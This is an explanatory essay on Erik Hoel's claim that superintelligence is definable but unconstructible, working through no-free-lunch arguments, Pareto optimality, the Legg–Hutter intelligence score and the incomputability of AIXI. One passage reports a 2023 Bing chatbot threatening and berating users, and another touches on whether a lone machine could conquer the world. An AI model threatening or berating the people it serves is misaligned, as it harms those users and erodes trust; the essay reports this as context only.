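# Superintelligence as a definable but unconstructible system

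## The argument and its terms

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence, usually imagined as a machine, that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and most of the debate since has been about how such a machine might arise and whether people could control it. A smaller group of writers doubts that it could exist at all. One of them, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, argued in a July 2017 essay that people can define a superintelligence but never build one.

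Hoel's main comparison is between superintelligence and an organism that has higher fitness (more success at surviving and reproducing) in every possible environment than the fittest living species there. This organism would have to tolerate heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal that survives drying and freezing), multiply faster than bacteria, and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel calls it definable but not constructible, and he thinks the same is true of superintelligence. He writes that no single brain or neural network plays perfect Go, picks two matching pixels out of television static, moves with agility, comes up with a funny story, bluffs at poker, factors immense numbers, and also plans world domination.

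### The premises

Hoel does not number his steps, but the argument comes apart into four:

1. One can describe an organism that outdoes every living species in every environment, but no such organism can exist.
2. The reason is a general "no free lunch" principle: adapting a system to one set of conditions handicaps it in others.
3. Intelligence stands to problems as fitness stands to environments, so the same principle governs both.
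4. Therefore one can describe a superintelligence, but none can exist.

The impossible organism alone would prove little about minds, so Hoel uses the no free lunch principle to extend the argument from bodies to brains. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a theorem of the same name, under which an algorithm's better results on one class of problems come with worse results on another when all possible problems count equally. Hoel does not rest his case on the theorem because, he says, such proofs hold only under their assumptions, and this one covers all possible problems without regard to which are likely to come up. He treats it as one concrete example of a broader principle that he believes holds across evolution, learning and engineering.

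That broader principle has no proof, and Hoel leaves open whether it always holds. He writes that a mutation that helps an organism in its present environment will "often, perhaps always" hurt it in others. If some improvements do no harm in other environments, a designer can look for those and combine them. The argument then needs a further claim, which Hoel does not make, that such improvements run out early.

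Hoel does have a reply to the most obvious objection, which is that nobody cares about all possible environments, most of which would be gibberish to any creature. He says that no organism has high fitness even in the environments that are merely likely on Earth, and that the principle should apply more as the environment becomes more changeable and as likelihood spreads more evenly over different environments. A critic who refutes the version about all possible environments must therefore still answer a more interesting, empirical claim about the world we live in.

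A reader objected early on to the step from fitness to intelligence, pointing out that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the no free lunch theorems. Hoel answered that he had never denied that the landscape of intelligence has hills and valleys. His point was that it has no highest peak, just as fitness has none. This seems right, but it concedes a lot, because a landscape with no highest peak can still have many peaks far above ours. A reader suggested that there may be a large class of minds, all way above us, with different trade-offs and no clear winner among them.

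Hoel distinguishes superhuman intelligence from superintelligence. Einstein was superhuman compared with many people who have lived. Hoel rules out only "effectively an omniscience genie of infinite self-improvement", which is how he reads Bostrom's idea of superintelligence. His conclusion is therefore narrower than it first sounds. It doesn't cover everything that fits the definition near the start of his essay, where a superintelligence is an entity next to which humans would seem like children at minimum, or ants at maximum. Something could make us look like children without being omniscient or beating every specialist in their own field.

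As a fallback, he argues that even if somebody built a general intelligence that did fairly well across a very broad range of problems, specialists that sacrifice some abilities to improve others would outcompete it. This argument assumes that such a system can exist, so it can't support the claim that general intelligence is impossible.

### Kelly, and two pictures of intelligence

Hoel was building on Kevin Kelly's essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), published three months before his own. Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, makes five claims against the expectation of a superhuman AI: that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing; that humans do not have general-purpose minds and AIs will not either; that cost will constrain reproducing human thinking in another material; that no dimension of intelligence is infinite; and that intelligence is only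 one factor in progress.

Kelly spends most of his effort arguing that intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, he says, because no single measure of it exists. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is less capable in other respects. Machines are already ahead of us in some dimensions (a calculator at arithmetic, a search engine at memory), and Kelly expects them to pull ahead in many more, but he doesn't expect any one machine to do everything we do better than we do.

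But Kelly's conclusion does not follow just from intelligence having many dimensions. If one runner is faster than another at every distance from 100 metres to the marathon, we can say who is better without a single scale of "running". Likewise, a mind that did better than another at every problem would rank above it, however many kinds of problem there were. Kelly also needs a reason why gains in one dimension must bring losses in another. He gives it under his second heading as an engineer's maxim, "You cannot optimize every dimension." He says a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as specialized agents do. Hoel turned this idea into a principle.

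Kelly also reasonably asks why the limit of intelligence should be far above us, and why we could not already be at the maximum. In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an early reply to Kelly and Hoel, the blogger Kaura observes that Kelly offers no positive evidence for a nearby limit, only a lack of evidence for a distant one. Kaura also discusses a passage in which Hoel compared mental abilities to sliders, most of them linked so that raising one lowers another, and cited savants as evidence. The sliders and the savants do not appear in the text Hoel later republished.

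Hoel traces most of Kelly's objections to a single disagreement about what intelligence is. He calls the believers' picture "deistic". It treats intelligence as one variable, with rocks at the bottom and a godlike AI at the top, and omniscience, or something humans could not distinguish from it, is a possible value. He calls the sceptics' picture "evolutionary". It treats intelligence as adaptation to some niche in the enormous space of possible problems. Different intelligences live side by side, like the plants, birds and worms on the "tangled bank" at the end of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, so one AI flies the plane and another filters the spam. The word "deistic" does not settle which picture is correct, and Hoel says he does not mean it to. Other views are also possible. For example, someone could hold that abilities are many and partly in conflict, and still expect a machine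 to surpass humans in nearly all of them.

### Hoel's later statements

Hoel republished the essay some years later with a note on what had changed. He granted that individual agents could by then do very well across multiple tasks without switching between separate modules, and that language processing had improved massively. He now expected to see human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime, but he stood by the generalized principle and still thought true superintelligence impossible.

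In a follow-up, *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, Hoel mentions the "probable incoherence" of a true superintelligence but sets the point aside for the sake of argument. He then imagines a system a hundred times smarter than a human in every domain we engage in. It would still lose at chess to a weak player if it began with only its king and pawns, and at the strategy game StarCraft to a great human player who had a 30-second head start. Hoel concludes that intelligence often matters less than resources and position, and that a lone machine could not conquer the world. This argument differs from the one about the organism because it concerns how much any agent could achieve in a bad situation. If it holds, it holds even for an agent with no weaknesses.

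In 2017 Hoel had thought the danger from superintelligence "radically overblown". In February 2023, after Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that threatened and berated some of its users, he declared in *I am Bing, and I am evil* (2023) that artificial general intelligence had arrived, in "an extremely beta form", and called for activism, even panic. He did not retract the impossibility claim, but he stopped treating it as a reason for calm. He wrote that he was not fully confident in thought experiments about runaway superintelligence, and that the existential risk was real whether or not they were sound. The impossibility claim is compatible with that risk, since a rival species does not have to be omniscient to be dangerous.

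Hoel returned to the limits of the technology in autumn 2024 with *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level*, which argued that the underlying models had stopped getting much smarter and that companies were compensating with search, in which a model produces and compares many candidate answers before choosing one. He thought this a bad sign for hopes of general intelligence or superintelligence, since a thousand physics undergraduates do not add up to one Einstein. When a reader asked what exactly was holding the models back, Hoel said he was not sure and that there was no great theory of their limits.

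Later progress counts against the forecast of a plateau. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the best score on the Capabilities Index, kept by the research group Epoch AI, rose from about 142 in December 2024 to 167 in September 2026. This progress has less bearing on the 2017 argument, which was about what no system could ever do, whatever the method.

### A game with two buttons

Testing that argument requires terms that apply to both organisms and programs, and a very small game is enough to introduce them. A box has two buttons, left and right, and the player gets ten presses. In one version of the box, the left button always gives a point and the right button never does. In the other version, the buttons are reversed. The player cannot tell from the outside which version it is, but sees after each press whether it gave a point.

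An agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes, and its policy is its complete rule for choosing them. An environment receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Habitats, examinations and whole worlds are all environments in this sense. An agent's performance in an environment is the reward it can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the maximum possible reward.

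Of three example agents, one always presses the left button and another always presses the right. The third flips a coin for its first press, then stays with the same button as long as it gives a reward and switches when it doesn't.

| Agent | Left-paying box | Right-paying box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coin flip, then learn | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

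The learner gets its first press wrong half the time and the other nine right, so it averages 9.5 points. It is a generalist, and in each box a specialist beats it. No policy can avoid this, because the agent makes its first press before it has anything to learn from, and whichever button it favours is wrong in one of the boxes. The game so far supports Hoel's argument, since an agent that scores 1 in both boxes is easy to describe but impossible to build.

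If the agents get a thousand presses, the learner still loses only half a point on average, so its performance rises to 0.9995 in both boxes. It would be odd to call the learner handicapped, even though it still never beats the specialist in either box.

Hoel treats several different standards as one. His organism has to beat the best living species in every environment. A few lines later he denies that any organism has "a high fitness" in all of them, a much weaker standard, which the learner in the game meets. For minds, he requires perfection, as in perfect Go. To show that superintelligence is definable, he borrows a measure from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that is a weighted average over problems. If the two boxes count equally, the learner has the best average any agent can get in this game, but it comes first in neither box. So proving that nothing comes first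 everywhere does not prove that nothing has a very high average.

The argument about organisms also does not fully carry over to agents. Of the four feats that Hoel asks of his organism, only hunting depends mainly on choosing actions well. The others, including heat tolerance, depend on what a body is made of and how fast it can copy itself. A membrane that holds together in a deep-sea vent may well work poorly somewhere colder, but that trade-off comes from the physical properties of membranes. Separate evidence is needed to show that decision rules have similar trade-offs.

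### Three senses of "unconstructible"

Hoel uses "not constructible" as if it had one meaning. But a described system can fail to be built for at least three reasons, which require different kinds of evidence.

Some phrases are good English but describe nothing that could exist. There is no "largest whole number", for example, because adding 1 to any whole number gives a larger one. Likewise, no agent could score 1 in both boxes, so neither more money nor new technology would make it possible to build one.

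Something can fit a description without being computable, meaning that no computer program could produce it, even with unlimited time and memory. The standard example is a complete list that says, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Each program does one or the other, so a correct list exists. But suppose a program, the checker, could always give the right answer. Someone could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist. The argument goes back to Alan Turing in 1936.

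Some problems are computable but take too much computation to solve. Chess is a finite game, so a program could in principle work backwards from every final position and play perfectly. But chess has something like 10^44 legal positions, and a machine that processed a billion billion of them per second would need about three billion billion years, hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe. Of the three barriers, only this one can change. Checkers, with roughly 5 × 10^20 positions, also once looked hopeless, until Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

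Hoel mostly seems to mean that nothing fits the definition. He says there "isn't any actual such thing" as the universal organism. But in the same essay he draws on his doctoral work on integrated systems to say that big ones are hard to make, which is a point about practical difficulty, and then posits that no constructible system performs all functions perfectly. Kelly is clearer about which barrier he means, at least in one passage. He says that all computation is equivalent given infinite memory and time, but that no real computer has either, so a machine that could imitate human thought in principle might be far too slow in practice. That is an argument from practical difficulty, and it is weaker than the other two kinds in one respect, because falling short of the ideal may not matter much. Nobody has built a perfect chess player, but IBM's Deep Blue, an imperfect one, beat the world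 champion in 1997.

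## Outperforming every agent in every environment

Hoel's superorganism must have, in every possible environment, more fitness than "the highest fitness of any extant organism in any of those environments". That phrase, from The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch* (the current version of the 2017 essay), is precise enough to put into symbols. Let V(a, e) stand for the performance of agent a in environment e, on the scale from 0 to 1, and let S be the candidate superintelligence. The requirement is then:

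V(S, e) > V(a, e) for every existing agent a and every environment e

Hoel's examples show that he means to compare organisms within one environment at a time. Read literally, his wording would also require S to do better in a desert than bacteria do in warm broth.

An agent that meets the requirement strictly dominates all existing agents. Dominance (or weak dominance, where the contrast matters) requires only that an agent do at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. S matches another agent if it does at least as well in every environment, whether or not it ever does better.

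The word "existing" matters here. No agent can outperform every possible agent, because it is a possible agent itself and can't outperform itself.

### Ceilings

No agent can strictly outperform every other agent in every environment, as noughts and crosses shows. If a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, nobody can expect more than 0.5 against a faultless opponent, because two faultless players always draw. Many children can achieve that score, so a superintelligence could only equal them. The same is true of any environment in which an existing agent gets the best possible score.

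Hoel notes in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* that many real problems have no drastically better solution for a cleverer mind to find. The AI researchers Leike and Hutter (2015) give the extreme cases in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Whatever the agent does, their "heaven" environment always gives a reward of 1 and their "hell" environment always gives 0. A short program can run either one, so both are computable. All agents tie in both, so no agent, however intelligent, can strictly outperform another in every computable environment.

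Hoel would lose little by conceding this. He could instead require only weak dominance, meaning that the agent never does worse than any other and sometimes does better. Such an agent would still deserve to be called a superintelligence. Ceilings make weak dominance easier to achieve, because a specialist can't outscore a generalist that already has the maximum score. A program that plays a hundred games and never makes a mistake at noughts and crosses matches the best noughts-and-crosses specialist in the world. Hoel's argument works only if there are environments where the generalist can't reach the specialist's score.

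### Two doors

Two environments are enough to show that no agent can do best in every environment. In both, an agent stands in front of two doors. In the first, the left door gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and the right door gives 0. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The agent must make one permanent choice with no information about which environment it is in.

There is an agent that always chooses left and another that always chooses right, and each gets a perfect score in one of the two environments. All that matters about any other agent is the probability p that it chooses left. The two environments look identical until the choice, so p must be the same in both, no matter how the agent decides or how long it thinks.

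| | Left door pays | Right door pays |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 |
| Left with probability p | p | 1 − p |
| Best score in each environment | 1 | 1 |

An agent needs p = 1 to match "always left" in the first environment and p = 0 to match "always right" in the second, so no agent can match both. The two scores add up to 1 for every agent, so whatever an agent gains in one environment it loses in the other, and no value of p dominates any other. This proves that the kind of trade-off Hoel believes in exists for these two environments.

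In the game with two buttons, an agent could recover from a wrong first press. Here, an agent that makes the wrong first choice can never recover, however long the game goes on. More memory or faster hardware wouldn't help, because the agent has no information on which to base the choice. An agent that scores 1 behind both doors is therefore impossible in the strongest of the three senses, meaning that nothing fits the description.

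However, "always left" is a strange specialist, because it does well in one environment by luck, without any knowledge of doors. Its success there requires no intelligence, so a thoughtful agent's failure to match it tells us very little about how intelligent that agent is.

Hutter published a version of this example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), long before Hoel's essay. It describes two environments, numbered 0 and 1, and an agent whose first action is either 0 or 1. If the action matches the environment's number, the agent goes to heaven, and otherwise it goes to hell. An agent that knew the number would collect m points in m steps, but a deterministic agent that doesn't know it collects nothing in one of the two environments. Hutter concludes that "No single agent can perform well in both environments". The example shows that no universal agent can come close to the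 best score in every environment, including his own agent, AIXI, which he designed to have the best average score.

Hutter writes that "one shouldn't blame somebody too much who makes a single wrong decision" when they had too little information to make the right one, and he suggests counting the choice as one mistake instead of m lost points. This seems a sensible way to judge intelligence, but it would be a poor way to judge fitness, because an animal that eats a poisonous mushroom dies whether or not it could have known better. The analogy between fitness and intelligence, which Hoel's argument depends on, is therefore weaker in the same environments where the trade-off is easiest to prove.

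In Hutter's second example, the agent can recover from mistakes but may make many of them. Only one of many possible actions earns a reward, and the agent has to find it by trial and error. If the action is entering a four-digit code, there are 10,000 possibilities. Whatever order the agent tries them in, it will fail 9,999 times if the correct code is the last. Yet for every code, some possible agent enters it on the first try, again by luck.

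### Adding a clue

If each door has a lamp, and the lamp above the rewarded door lights up before the agent chooses, an agent that goes to the lit door scores 1 in both environments. It dominates both "always left" and "always right", since it matches each in one environment and beats it in the other. The conflict disappears, even though the doors give the same rewards as before, because the agent no longer has to behave the same way in both environments.

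If the lamp lights the rewarded door only nine times out of ten, an agent that follows it scores 0.9 in both environments. This is a far better record than either simple agent's, but it doesn't dominate them, because each still scores 1 in the environment that suits it.

Following the lamp also works only because the lamp is accurate in every environment on the list. If we add two environments in which it lights up above the wrong door, neither agent dominates the other. Across the four environments (accurate lamp with the reward on the left, accurate with the reward on the right, misleading with the reward on the left, misleading with the reward on the right), following the lamp scores 1, 1, 0, 0, and "always left" scores 1, 0, 1, 0. Anyone who wants one agent to come out on top has to specify which environments to exclude.

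In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) generalizes the agent that follows the lamp. He combines any two agents, A and B, into a "team" that waits for its first observation, which in his model is a number. If the number is even, the team acts as A from then on, and if it is odd, the team acts as B. If A is at least as good as B in every environment that opens with an even number, and B is at least as good as A in all the others, then the team is at least as good as both in every environment.

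This has some bearing on Hoel's list of feats that no single brain combines. Playing Go, playing poker and factoring large numbers are easy to tell apart. An agent can see which task it faces before it acts, so the two-door argument gives no reason why one system couldn't do all of them well. Any conflict between Go and poker must come from something else, such as limited memory or skills that interfere with each other during learning. A commenter on The Intrinsic Perspective made the related point that software can temporarily change its architecture to suit a task. Bodies are much less flexible. An orca stranded in dry moss couldn't turn into a tardigrade to survive there, even though it would have clear evidence of its environment.

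### A list of records

The statement "for each environment, some agent is best" does not imply "some agent is best in each environment", which reverses the order of the quantifiers "each" and "some". For example, every race can have a winner without any one runner winning them all.

The table of world records in athletics illustrates what the first statement does give us. It has entries for the 100 metres, the marathon and the shot put, each achieved by a real person. The table is well defined, but no one expects a single athlete to match every record in it.

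The corresponding table for agents is the upper envelope. For each environment e, it gives the highest value of V(a, e) among the agents under consideration:

U(e) = the largest V(a, e) over all those agents

In the two-door example, U is 1 in both environments (see the last row of the table above), although no agent scores 1 in both. With the honest lamps, U is still 1 in both, and one agent also scores 1 in both.

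When Hoel writes of the highest fitness of any extant organism in each environment, he is defining U, a list of numbers. That part of his definition is sound. He then asks for a single organism that scores higher than the number on the list in every environment. This superorganism "is definable", as he says, in the sense that we can define the list and the condition an organism would have to meet, but the definition doesn't show that any such organism exists.

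An organization could reach the upper envelope if it employed every specialist and had a dispatcher who always knew which environment had come up. Hutter's mathematical counterpart is a policy that knows the true environment in advance, which he calls "optimal (but infeasible)" in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that an agent that starts out ignorant of its environment has to explore, and can't act optimally while it does. In this setting, the gap between the envelope and the best that one agent can do comes from not knowing the environment in advance.

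Outperforming every agent in every environment requires that a highest score exist in each one. Leike and Hutter ensure this by assuming a finite number of actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and weights on future rewards that have a finite sum. Planning without such limits can fail badly. Hutter's 2000 report *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes an environment in which 10 idle steps earn the agent 100 rewarded ones, 11 idle steps earn 121, and so on. An agent that knows when its life will end waits for a while and then collects, but one that plans for an unlimited future can always improve its plan by waiting a little longer, so it waits for ever and collects nothing.

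### No agent dominates any other

The two doors are a pair of environments chosen so that no agent does best in both. Leike and Hutter proved that the same problem arises when all computable environments are included. If two agents behave differently in a way that affects their scores, each outscores the other in at least one environment.

Their theorem concerns Pareto optimality, an idea from economics. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. The theorem is that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class of environments that includes all the computable ones. The proof is short, and it works by turning any claim of dominance against itself:

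1. Suppose that agent B dominates agent A. Then B does better than A in some environment, so the two can't always act alike.
2. Find the earliest point at which they part ways. Up to there, both have taken the same actions and received the same observations and rewards. Then A takes some action, which we can call x, and B takes a different one.
3. Build an environment that plays back those same observations and rewards, and then responds to the next action. If the action is x, the environment pays 1 for ever. If it is anything else, the environment pays 0 for ever.
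4. In this environment A and B earn the same amount until they part, after which A gets everything and B gets nothing. So B doesn't dominate A after all.

Leike and Hutter call the new environment a "buddy" of A. Every policy has buddies like this, which prevent any rival from dominating it. The environment where the left door gives the reward is a buddy of "always left". It is the simplest case, because the two agents differ in their first action.

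The buddy environment is computable even when the agents aren't, because its program only has to store a finite sequence of past events and one action. It doesn't have to compute what A or B would do in other situations. The 2015 proof covers agents that don't randomize, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends it to those that do. In that version, the buddy environment rewards an action that A is more likely to take than B is. For example, if A chooses the left door with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5, A does better on average in the environment that rewards choosing the left door.

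It follows that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. This includes agents that no computer could run, because the proof doesn't depend on how an agent arrives at its actions. An agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment only by making the same choices wherever they could affect its score. An agent that matched an orca in this way would fail to match any animal that chooses differently.

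Hoel's conclusion is therefore true under this reading, and it has much firmer support than he gave it, because it doesn't depend on an analogy with evolution or a general principle about trade-offs. If "superintelligence" means an agent that dominates all others over all computable environments, no such agent exists. "Definable but not constructible" even understates this result, since it suggests that the agent exists in some sense but engineers can't build it.

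However, the theorem doesn't show that machines can't be much smarter than people. It applies to every pair of agents, so a human being doesn't dominate a lizard, and a chess champion doesn't dominate a player who resigns on the first move, because some computable environment rewards resigning on the first move. If a failure to dominate ruled out machines much smarter than people, it would also rule out people being much smarter than lizards. Most of us think people are much smarter than lizards, so being smarter can't require dominance over all computable environments.

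Specialists reached a similar conclusion for their own reasons. Hutter proved in 2002 that his agent was Pareto optimal and counted this in its favour, although he described Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for being optimal and wanted stronger conditions as well. In 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing, and concluded that Pareto optimality is not a useful criterion. Bill Hibbard had already explained in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that it guarantees little in practice. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by Hutter's universal agent, he says, because it starts out knowing nothing about Earth. Google's driving system would do much better here but worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving, so neither dominates the other, even though Google's system is clearly the better choice for driving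 a car.

### Smaller classes of environments

It is fair to object that the buddy environments in the proof are contrived. Nobody expects to end up in a world that follows a fixed script and then rewards one arbitrary action forever, and Hoel himself prefers to talk about environments that are likely to occur on Earth. But a modest restriction on the environments doesn't remove the problem. Leike and Hutter note that a buddy environment needs only a finite number of internal states, some of them hidden from the agent, so their result already holds for much smaller classes than the class of all computable environments. Choices like the two doors also occur in ordinary life, as when a forager finds two unfamiliar mushrooms and has no way to test them.

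Some restrictions on the environments make dominance possible. In Alexander's example, any agent A has a lazy twin that behaves exactly like A until it has collected a certain total reward, then skips every turn. A does not dominate the twin over all computable environments, because some reward skipping and others punish an agent for playing on. Alexander excludes these environments by requiring that rewards are never negative and a skipped turn always earns 0. In the restricted class, A never does worse than its twin, and it dominates the twin as long as playing on earns something in at least one environment.

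Under other restrictions, no agent does best in every environment, but the shortfall is very small. Hutter expected a single universal agent to come close to the best possible total in all "passive" environments, where the agent's outputs don't influence what happens next. A wrong weather forecast, for example, loses one point but doesn't change the weather.

Environments that respond to the agent can be nearly as harmless, provided the agent can always recover. Hutter's 2002 paper considers ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the current state, the next state depends only on that state and the agent's action, and the agent can always get from any state to any other. Hutter showed that there is a single policy whose average reward approaches the best possible average in every such environment over time. More generally, he proved that if any policy can do this for a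 class of environments, so can an agent that maximizes its weighted average reward over the class. The two-button box is an ergodic Markov decision process, and its learner's average reward approaches the best possible average.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a similar result for an agent that repeatedly picks an environment at random, weighted by how plausible each one currently seems, and acts for a while as though that environment were the real one. The agent's average loss per step shrinks towards zero if the true environment always allows recovery from mistakes and the agent's weighting of future rewards meets mild conditions. If the environment contains traps, no agent can have such a guarantee, because it may fall into one before it has learned anything.

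Even in environment classes where agents can recover from mistakes, the learner's early errors keep it slightly below the best score any agent gets in each environment, so a strict reader of Hoel could still say that no agent matches all the others. In these classes, the best specialist's average lead per step becomes negligible over a long lifetime, but where traps come without warning, it can equal the specialist's entire score.

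## The best average agent, and why it cannot be computed

No agent is best in every environment, but one can be best on average. An average needs weights, and with infinitely many environments the weights can't all be equal. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives more weight to simpler environments. Hoel used their measure to show that a superintelligence is definable, so his claim that nobody can construct one should hold for this definition too.

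### The Legg–Hutter score

An agent's Legg–Hutter score is a sum over every computable environment e:

score(a) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) × V(a, e)

V(a, e) is agent a's performance in environment e. Legg and Hutter keep it between 0 and 1 by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. A computable environment can involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities.

K(e) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them. These lengths depend on the reference machine that runs the programs, so changing the machine can change how agents rank.

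The remaining part, 2^(−K(e)), is the environment's weight. Each extra bit in the program halves this weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. These weights, which make up the universal prior, add up to no more than 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that rewards the same preference for simplicity. Their measure gives more weight to environments that follow the simpler pattern, so an agent that bets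 on that pattern does better on average.

An environment's complexity does not determine how hard it is. For example, an environment with very intricate rules is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The score favours generalists by design. Legg and Hutter place Deep Blue very low because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue does badly at almost everything else. They rank it below a crude learner that only records which action brought the most reward after each observation. Hoel's specialists outcompete a generalist in their own fields, but most would score lower than it on this measure.

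### Three environments

A small example shows how an agent can have the best total and still get no reward in one environment. An agent again chooses once between a left and a right door, but this time a bell may ring first. The first environment has a weight of 1/2, no bell, and a reward behind the left door. The second has a weight of 1/4, a bell, and a reward behind the right door. The third has a weight of 1/8, no bell, and a reward behind the right door. The environments would have these weights if their shortest programs were 1, 2 and 3 bits long.

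| Agent | No bell, left pays (1/2) | Bell, right pays (1/4) | No bell, right pays (1/8) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Left if silent, right if bell | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Right if silent, left if bell | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |

The table includes every agent that doesn't randomize, and randomizing can't beat the best of them. The third agent has the highest total, twice that of "always right", yet "always right" beats it in the third environment. The upper envelope is 1 in all three environments, which would give a total of 0.875, but no agent can reach it because the first and third environments look identical when the agent has to choose.

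As with the two doors, an agent can do worse than a lucky guesser without being less intelligent. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player has noticed the pattern and says yes, but this time the man shoots the player. Someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and survived. Legg and Hutter conclude that a test of intelligence should reward the choices most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, even though they sometimes fail.

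### AIXI step by step

AIXI does for all computable environments what the third agent does for three. Whenever it has to act, it goes through these steps:

1. It takes every program that computes an environment and gives each one its weight from the universal prior.
2. It feeds each program the actions it has taken so far and discards the program if the output differs from what it actually observed. If a program involves chance, AIXI reduces its weight according to how improbable the program made those observations.
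3. It rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. The result is a mixture of environments that gives a probability for every possible response to every possible action.
4. It works through all possible futures, assuming that it will also choose its later actions in the best way, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

In the example with the bell, silence rules out the second environment. The other two have weights of 1/2 and 1/8, which become 4/5 and 1/5 after rescaling, so AIXI expects 0.8 from the left door and 0.2 from the right. If the bell rings, only the second environment remains and AIXI goes right.

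The fourth step matters when a good outcome requires an initial sacrifice. Legg and Hutter imagine a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a small reward at every step, while climbing earns nothing until the ride down, which earns several times as much. An agent that looks only one step ahead will climb only by accident. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, explains that the same planning lets AIXI explore without a separate rule, because trying an unfamiliar action has a high expected reward whenever the information is likely to lead to more reward later.

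No agent, computable or not, has a higher Legg–Hutter score than AIXI on the same reference machine. The score is the weighted average of an agent's expected rewards in the separate environments. This equals its expected reward in the mixture, which AIXI maximizes.

### Why no program can run AIXI

A programmer would get stuck on the second step. A candidate program may run for a long time without producing anything, and implementing AIXI requires knowing whether it ever will. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. Computing Kolmogorov complexity runs into the same problem, since finding the shortest program that produces a given string requires knowing whether any shorter program would eventually produce it.

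This shows only that the obvious method fails, and perhaps some cleverer program could choose the same actions in another way. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that none can:

1. Suppose that some program always chooses AIXI's actions.
2. Build an environment that runs a copy of this program. As long as the agent does what the copy would do, the environment pays 0. From the first time the agent does anything else, it pays 1 for ever.
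3. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight above zero, say 0.001.
4. In this environment, AIXI receives 0 over and over, and gradually learns to predict that its own behaviour will keep earning 0. Eventually the average future reward it expects per step falls below 0.001.
5. But the environment has fitted every observation perfectly, so its weight has not dropped below 0.001. A different action would earn 1 at every later step if this environment were the real one, so its expected reward is at least 0.001. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it would have switched. This contradicts the assumption that it always does what the copy does.

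AIXI is the clearest case of an agent that people can define but cannot build. Unlike an agent that dominates all others, it exists mathematically, as a rule that assigns an action to every history, but no program can carry out that rule.

Agents with a fixed lifespan are an exception. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent that will take only 100 actions has finitely many policies to choose from, so a program could store the best one as a table. With two possible observations at each step, the table would have about 10^30 entries. A program that behaves exactly like AIXI for 100 steps therefore exists, but no general method finds the right table for every lifespan.

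The difficulty comes more from AIXI's ignorance of its environment, which forces it to consider every possible program, than from planning. Leike and Hutter show that if the agent knows which computable environment it is in, and that environment never ends, a program can plan as close to perfectly as anyone likes, though it may take a very long time.

### How close a program can come

Some incomputable things are easier to approximate than others. A problem is limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. The halting problem is limit computable because a program can run another program, answer "runs forever" in the meantime, and change the answer if that program stops. Leike and Hutter think that any ideal agent should be at least limit computable, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to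 practical research.

AIXI with an unlimited future, as Hutter originally defined it, fails this test on at least some reference machines, for two reasons. First, if two actions have exactly the same expected reward, a program can calculate both rewards to more and more decimal places without ever establishing that they are equal. Either action would be equally good, but the definition requires AIXI to determine whether there is a tie. Second, the original definition counts only rewards in futures that go on for ever. Offered a choice between a reward of 1 just before the world ends and a tiny reward in a world that continues with nothing more to gain, this version of AIXI chooses the tiny reward.

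Leike and Hutter repair both faults. They count all rewards, including those in worlds that end, and they allow the agent to fall short of the best possible value by a small margin, which can shrink towards zero over time. The resulting agent is limit computable. It is still not computable in general, because on some reference machines an agent that stayed within a small enough margin after every possible history could solve the halting problem.

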